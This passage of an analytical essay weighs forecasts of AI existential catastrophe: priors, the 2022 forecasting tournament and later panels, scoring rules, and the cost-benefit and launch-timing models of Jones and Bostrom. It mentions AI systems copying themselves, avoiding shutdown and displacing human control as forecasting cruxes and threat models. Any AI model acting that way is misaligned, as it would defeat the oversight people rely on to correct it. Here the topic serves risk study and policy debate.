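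The cube factory example supports permissivism, since nobody has yet found a rule that always yields one prior however the problem is described. A defender of uniqueness can say that the correct prior exists even though nobody has a formula for it, just as one novel may be better than another without a formula to prove it. But then nobody can use that prior to settle an argument about AI. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and a pessimist who starts at 50% may each be unable to show that the other has made a mistake.

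Some priors are irrational even under permissivism. A prior of exactly 0 or 1 rules out learning, and a credence that changes when someone rewords the question is incoherent. People must also apply the same standards to predictions they like and predictions they dislike.

The choice of prior would matter less if evidence soon overwhelmed it, as it often does elsewhere. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will agree closely after watching ten thousand tosses. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI existential catastrophe at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and a pessimist puts it at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If shared evidence favours catastrophe with a combined likelihood ratio of a million, both end up above 99.8%. With a ratio of 10, the sceptic reaches 1% and the pessimist 91%. Although both have multiplied their odds by the same number, the gap between them has grown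 from about 50 percentage points to about 90. It closes only when the evidence is strong enough to push both of them close to certainty.

Evidence about superintelligence is much weaker than that. If each new finding had a likelihood ratio of 4/3, it would take 24 independent findings, all pointing the same way, to bring the sceptic to about 50%. Even that assumes the two agree on how strong each finding is. If the sceptic thinks a clean safety test halves the odds of danger, and the pessimist thinks a dangerous system would have passed it anyway, more tests of the same kind could widen their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly reflect the priors people already hold. They note that few participants in one large forecasting tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another.

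## How much expert forecasts of AI catastrophe are worth

People who cannot defend a starting probability of their own often borrow one from somebody who knows more. Patients sensibly do this with surgeons, who have seen how many similar operations turned out. AI researchers know a great deal about AI systems, but none has seen a superintelligence or an extinction caused by one. Their forecasts might still reflect evidence that other people lack, or they might be priors like anyone else's.

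### The tournament of 2022

Even Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise in forecasting existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting events up to two years ahead. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

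The organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted the others accurately. The method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they can best predict other hard-working participants by expecting them to get closer to it too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this when there is little evidence to find. The easiest way to predict the others may then be to stay close to a number everyone has already seen.

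The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing clues as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if the participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried the others would be.

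This pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 has no reason to predict anything dramatic for 2024. Two people with very different priors can also remain far apart without being stubborn if the evidence they share is weak. It is harder to excuse how little the participants learned from the disagreement itself. If dozens of capable people have read the same arguments and reached a figure eight times lower or higher than one's own, that is at least some evidence that one is mistaken.

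### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 shorter-range tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts had given each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters had. This early record doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice that anyone who trusted either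 group should prefer the superforecasters. They based that advice on past research, which had found that specialists forecast worse than trained generalists.

But it doesn't show that the experts understood the future better in general. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect more progress from their own technology, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI in 2022 and less accurate for hydrogen.

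The results also don't show whom to believe about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If applied to human extinction, that rule would be correct every year until extinction occurred.

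### A closer argument between two groups

The tournament's stalemate might have been due to a lack of effort. Several participants later complained of hasty notes and slow replies, and a commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the "concerned" group spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

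Both groups' estimates changed little. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

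Both groups put the chance at about 90% that, by 2100, AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that level, how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being, at 40% over the next thousand years, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether disaster will happen is therefore about when it will happen.

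The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about progress in alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about whether lethal technologies would appear or AI systems would be shown to seek power.

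These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These are roughly the two reference classes that divided Cowen and Alexander, and eight weeks of work did not settle which was better. The results are good evidence that much of an expert's forecast is a prior, though the twenty-two participants cannot represent expert opinion, since they were recruited for their disagreement and half of them came through a funder of work on AI risk and its circle.

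### Newer panels and surveys

People change their minds when they can observe what they are forecasting. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved.

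Even so, both groups may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for one model while the survey was still open.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's newest estimates of catastrophe, from May and June 2026, for two possible futures. The median expert puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years, so these are not estimates of extinction and can't be compared with the tournament's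 3% to find a trend. They do show how much the risk depends on the speed of AI progress, which can be partly predicted. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate the risk at 6%.

Surveys reach more people than panels but collect less information from each. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of an audience at Harvard University, whose median was around 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered a slightly differently worded question. Reports of survey results should therefore say who answered.

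Researchers' answers also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of reaching human level was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Estimates that move 13 years in one year cannot have been very firm, even if useful new evidence arrived in between.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers to find the reasons behind their views. They fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about seeking power, and those who knew less about it were less worried. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

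This is possible, but the correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate the risks was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a worry implausible do not usually study its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. Field also had respondents read short texts, most of them warnings about AI or other technologies, and their views hardly changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause, reading the arguments should have had more effect. The survey does show that when a government asks "AI experts" about extinction, most of the people who reply will not be experts on that risk.

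### The case against using the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem lies deeper than the choice of respondents. Their argument has four premises:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to someone who doubts it only with past cases, with a theory, or with a record of good judgement.
2. No past case is similar enough to extinction by AI.
3. No theory is reliable enough to calculate its probability.
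4. No record can show who is good at estimating it.

Some critics of expert forecasts conclude that nobody can justify a probability of AI extinction to a doubter, and that governments should not base costly restrictions on such a probability. The conclusion about governments also depends on a view about what governments owe their citizens.

The second premise is the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that similarity is a matter of degree, so the premise is a judgement that the available comparisons are too poor. That judgement is reasonable if the aim is a precise number.

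For the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an example from Sherlock Holmes, who says the chance of catching a suspect on a certain night is exactly two-thirds. Holmes can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he can't predict is which bust holds it. The premise that nobody has a comparable model of AI is hard to dispute. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and the estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control.

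The remaining reason to trust a forecaster is a good track record. We trust some weather forecasters without understanding their models, because it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why this can't work for AI extinction. First, forecasting skill may not transfer from one subject to another. No one would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Second, we would learn too late whether the forecasts were right. Third, extinction is rare, which they think makes exaggeration impossible to detect. This last reason is mathematical and can be checked.

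### How many questions it takes to catch an exaggerator

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better.

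Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they find that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before there was a 95% chance that F had the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Answering a hundred million questions at a hundred a day would take more than 2,700 years.

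The floor is ε = 0.01. F and G differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below the floor. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score, so its average over all questions is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck makes the scores vary between questions with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard error of √(0.1/N). This error has to be much smaller than F's average advantage, which requires N to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the log score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score.

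These figures depend on F and G answering different questions. Most of the luck in their scores then has nothing to do with rare events, because F may happen to get more questions that are close to coin-tosses than G, or more surprising outcomes. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on every question where the true probability is 1% or more, so that luck cancels out.

The following calculation is original and not from their essay. It changes only this one assumption. For an event with a true probability p below the floor, F's log score minus G's is

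- ln(p/ε) if the event happens, which is a loss for F
- about ε − p if it does not, which is a small gain

When p is spread evenly between 0 and ε, this difference has a mean of about ε/4 and a variance of about ε/4. Only a fraction ε of the questions are of this kind, so over all questions the mean and the variance are both about ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when F's expected total lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

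N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000

The same steps for the Brier score give a mean of ε³/3, a variance of ε⁴/3 and N ≈ 81,000. Both answers are roughly 10⁵, which is a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score and ten million times smaller than their figure for the Brier score. Both are approximate because the calculations assume that the questions are independent and that luck follows a bell curve.

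Only about 1,000 of the 108,000 questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing to the comparison. An organiser who could identify these rare events in advance would need to ask only those questions. G would expect about 11 of the events to happen, but probably only about five would.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who puts AI extinction at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the first also gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. This forecaster expects three of them to happen, but almost certainly none will. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that systematic exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong, though detecting it takes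 a long forecasting tournament.

Even that tournament could only reveal a forecaster's general habits. It could not score forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, which is a single question. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast will have implied a 99.62% chance of that outcome, and the experts' 3% forecast a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, which is almost no evidence for either forecast. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. A forecaster who is well calibrated on rare floods, coups and bank failures may also be badly wrong about superintelligence, for the same reason that the election expert may be wrong about aliens. The fourth premise therefore survives in a weaker form. A track record can expose people who inflate small probabilities in general, but it cannot show that anyone's estimate of AI extinction is accurate.

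### What the numbers are still good for

A familiar defence of forecasting is that people can sensibly give probabilities to events that happen only once. Alexander has argued this, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing articles that confidently said it would not. The invasion began on 24 February. The example shows that a unique event can be predictable, but these forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and compare past wars, so it does not show that an AI catastrophe is predictable.

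A better defence of explicit numbers is that people who don't give one usually rely on a hidden one. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is or isn't large enough to matter, but rarely state that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that numbers mislead too. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say that is about a thousand times higher than they would call techno-optimistic. The example supports Karger more than them, because without Khan's number this difference in meaning would probably have gone unnoticed. Phrases such as "very unlikely" are no safer, since 23 NATO officers who put numbers on phrases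 of this kind gave widely varying answers.

Numbers also let us catch inconsistencies. Suppose one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which the first gives a 1% chance and the second 80%. The chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe can't be greater than the chance of a catastrophe. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of the risk can therefore rise to at most one in 10,000, and the second's to at most 12.5%. If the first says such an attack would make them take the risk very seriously, one of their numbers is wrong. This check doesn't require a track record, but it can't show which number to change.

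Narayanan and Kapoor would rather forecasters predict milestones, such as test results or effects on employment, that can be checked against what happens. This is good advice, although milestones are harder to define than they look. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little.

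### Which way the forecasts lean

If experts' errors were independent, taking the median would remove many of them. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's on the questions whose outcomes are now known. But taking the median does not remove errors that experts share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. The models' answers probably reflect their training data, which include published polls of experts, so they should not be counted as 241 separate opinions. Human experts are more independent, but they too have read one another's estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier figures, four of which were 5%.

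Narayanan and Kapoor think the shared errors push estimates up. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI might end the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) can become a way to show commitment. Hobbyist forecasting overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. As commenters on the announcement noted, the overlap in the tournament was larger among the experts, about 42% of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

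They also suspect that the log score pushes forecasts up. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will report the high end to be safe. But as they explain in a note, the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. The mean is also the right number for calculating expected losses, so reporting it doesn't bias decisions.

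Other factors push estimates down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. One tournament participant, who put the chance of extinction at 22%, suspected that others took the 10% in the background material as the extreme view and did not want to look crazier than that. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and after the tournament they said their estimates of extinction would be more than four times as high if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The tournament's question also counted only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors, which excluded existential catastrophes in which people permanently lose control over the future but most of them survive.

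Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they set those reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to prove their case. That may be a fair political rule, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Nobody has measured the biases in either direction, so nobody can correct for them. The forecasts are most useful as evidence against extreme credences. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should be able to explain why the median superforecaster, from the more sceptical group, put the risk of extinction alone at about 1 in 260, and someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe has even more to explain. The forecasts leave most of the range between those extremes open.

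Even accurate forecasts would be hard to interpret because, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, it is unclear what P(doom) assumes people will do about the danger. If astronomers were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates because politicians had started to pay attention were partly forecasting mitigation, which a politician would undermine by treating the lower estimates as a reason to relax. To decide whether a measure is worth taking, a government needs two probabilities, one with the measure and one without it, and most surveys collect neither.

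## Comparing costs and benefits when the probability is uncertain

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody can rationally weigh a risk and its remedies without rational beliefs about their probability. But those beliefs need not be precise. The walker with the umbrella only needed to know whether the chance of rain was above or below 50%.

Break-even analysis applies the same idea to risk. Instead of starting with a probability, one works out the probability at which the decision would change, and then asks whether one's credence is clearly above or below it. For a measure that would lower the risk of a catastrophe, the formula is:

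break-even risk = cost of the measure / (loss in a catastrophe × share of the risk the measure removes)

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 per person and would remove a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The break-even risk is then 100 / (10,000,000 × 0.01), or 0.1%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3%, from the 2022 forecasting tournament, are both above that, so on these assumptions both people should support the programme. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should oppose it. If the programme cost $1,000 per person, the break-even risk would be 1%, and the superforecaster and the expert could no longer ignore their disagreement. (Someone whose credence is spread over a range should compare its mean with the break-even figure.)

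The method needs estimates of how much risk the measure would remove and how serious its drawbacks would be, but not a precise probability of catastrophe. The drawbacks may not be financial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and acknowledges that the treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. A government may also want to win the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest once the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy.

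### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making the AI safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity. Many experts think that the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000).

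In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and mitigation for about ten years. AI then either kills everyone or does not, in which case people live out their lives. Spending on mitigation lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and some risk remains however much people spend. The table gives the values Jones chose.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
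|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no mitigation | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 (if consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much) | fixed |
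| Weight on next year's well-being compared with this year's | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | 0 | fixed |

To find out when it is best to spend nothing, Jones works out what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the risk strikes, so the life at stake is worth about $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of average consumption. The removable risk is half of 1%, so removing it is worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. It is best to spend nothing if

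effectiveness × length of the period × willingness to pay < 1

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. The baseline values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, so the product falls to 1 when the risk is a third as large. The break-even risk is therefore about 0.33% by Jones's approximation, or 0.24% by the exact formula.

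Above that level, the recommended spending rises steeply, to 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 0.5% and 15.8% at the baseline risk of 1%. More effective mitigation does not always raise the recommended spending. If a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the recommended share would fall to 12.5%, because less money would remove most of that risk. If a year's GDP removed only 20%, the share would fall to 7.2%, because the money would achieve too little.

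Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. The best share of GDP was 8.1% on average. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%.

These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65.1% is not the probability that such spending is worthwhile. Nobody has measured the risk or the effectiveness of mitigation. Jones assumed that the risk was between 0 and 2% and treated every value in that range as equally likely, which is another use of the principle of indifference. When Jones extended the range to 10%, the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. The simulations show how the answer varies with the assumptions, but they give no evidence that the assumptions are correct.

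### A problem with the accounts

Jones's figures are also inconsistent. In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of one year's GDP, but it costs 158%, so the spending isn't justified.

The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as if they were one. This diagnosis is not from the paper, and it applies to the draft of March 2025. If we correct for it, the length of the period drops out of the condition, and it is best to spend nothing if

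effectiveness × willingness to pay < 1

The baseline now gives 0.3, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. The break-even risk is ten times higher than before, at about 3.3% by the approximation and 2.4% by the exact formula. The simulations use the same equation, so they also overstate the best level of spending.

Mitigation may still be worth its cost after the correction. One of Jones's variations gives future generations enough weight to triple the value of the lives at stake, a modest allowance for everyone not yet born. This would lower the corrected break-even risk to about 0.8%, making spending worthwhile again at a risk of 1%. The assumption about effectiveness matters even more. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. If the cheapest safety measures could remove a tenth of it for 1% of a year's GDP, the benefit at a 1% risk would be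 six times the cost, and the break-even risk would be about 0.17%.

Jones's simplest calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. To think it worthwhile, someone who puts the risk at 1% has to believe that the money would remove about a twelfth of it, and someone who puts it at 0.38%, more than a fifth. A sceptic can reasonably ask what the money would buy, and "safety research" is not a detailed enough answer for spending on that scale.

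### Whether to launch superintelligence

Jones assumes that people will build AI, so his calculation leaves out what they would lose by not building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether and when people should launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

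The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x and would otherwise give everyone 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a successful launch extended life only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

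The sceptical argument applies to the 1,400 years as much as to the catastrophe, since nobody has seen superintelligence cure ageing either. Suppose a safe superintelligence had only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40. They could then expect 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years from a safe launch. Even then, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 25%.

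Many people will conclude that life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Some of his later calculations therefore give less weight to each additional year as a life gets longer.

Bostrom also notes that x can stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. By the simple formula, a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would then raise average life expectancy, because the other three would live so long. The formula shows only when life expectancy rises. Bostrom does not call such a launch acceptable, and hardly anyone would.

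### Why waiting can be best

Even if having an operation today is better for a patient than never having it, waiting six months for a more skilful surgeon may be better than either. In Bostrom's model of timing, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year while they wait, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

Suppose the risk is now 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 45%, so the chance of a safe launch has risen from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%. During that year about 2.5% of people die and lose their chance of a much longer life. Waiting is clearly worthwhile at first, but the gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after about nine years it no longer makes up for the deaths.

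Bostrom gives a formula for the best launch date. Rearranging it gives a break-even risk for waiting:

break-even risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk, about 0.105 for a cut of 10% a year. The result is 18.6%. People gain the most years by launching at once if the current risk is below that, and by waiting until it falls to 18.6% if it is above.

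| Yearly cut in the risk | Break-even risk for waiting | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | If it is now 50% | If it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Even a government that knew the exact risk would need to know how fast research was reducing it to decide when to allow a launch. Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and people do not have to wait long when it is very fast. At a risk of 50%, the best policy is to launch immediately if research cuts the risk by 1% a year and to wait nearly a decade if it cuts it by 10%.

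Bostrom also considers what happens if people value future years less, by 3% for each year of delay. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, this discounting lengthens the best wait before launch from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With no safety progress, it changes the best policy from launching immediately to never launching. He adds that old and sick people gain from an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive the wait, while a cure for ageing from ordinary medicine would favour a later launch.

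Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers could then study that system directly. He therefore prefers rapid development followed by a pause of some months or a few years before full use. The pause should last longer if the system keeps failing safety tests. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer may be only a few months ahead of its competitors and unable to pause for long by itself.

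Government bans would last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways they could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be dangerously sudden. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. These risks could justify a shorter pause or a better-designed one, and choosing between the two would require further estimates.

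### The people Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the main reason to prevent extinction is the enormous number of people who might live later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that the new paper ignores these future people. He also objects that Bostrom mostly counts how long and how well people live, though people have other preferences, including that humanity should continue. And he thinks nobody should take such a momentous step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

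*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll doesn't show how much risk respondents would accept, or how they would answer if they expected superintelligence to cure a disease they had. Still, the result would be hard to reconcile with a policy of accepting an 18.6% risk.

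In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concedes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future people for later work. In comments on the online version, he argued that philosophers often work out what follows from one moral view at a time, as he had done in earlier papers that did count future people. He also thought that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether there are any.

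Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that readers will still draw from the paper. That criticism is too harsh on the method, since it is useful to know what follows if only existing people count. But Bostrom ends the paper with practical advice to move quickly towards the capability and slow down later, and he cannot justify that advice without the half of the analysis he postponed.

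Another reader of the online version calculated how much concern for future people could change the best launch date. With a risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best date for existing people is about eight months away and gives them an average of 1,120 more years. The reader then supposed that existing people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations. They could then wait 11 years and still have about 1,008 years each. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. A small concern for future people therefore delays the best date a great deal, mainly because people who expect to live for a thousand years can accept a long wait.

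### Why Jones and Bostrom can both be right

The two papers' conclusions are compatible because the papers address different choices. Jones, who seems to call for heavy spending to reduce a 1% risk, compares building AI and spending money on safety with building it and spending none. Bostrom, who seems to call for accepting risks many times larger, compares launching superintelligence with launching it later or never. In the same way, a patient can accept an operation with a 10% risk of death and still pay for an anaesthetist who would lower the risk to 9%.

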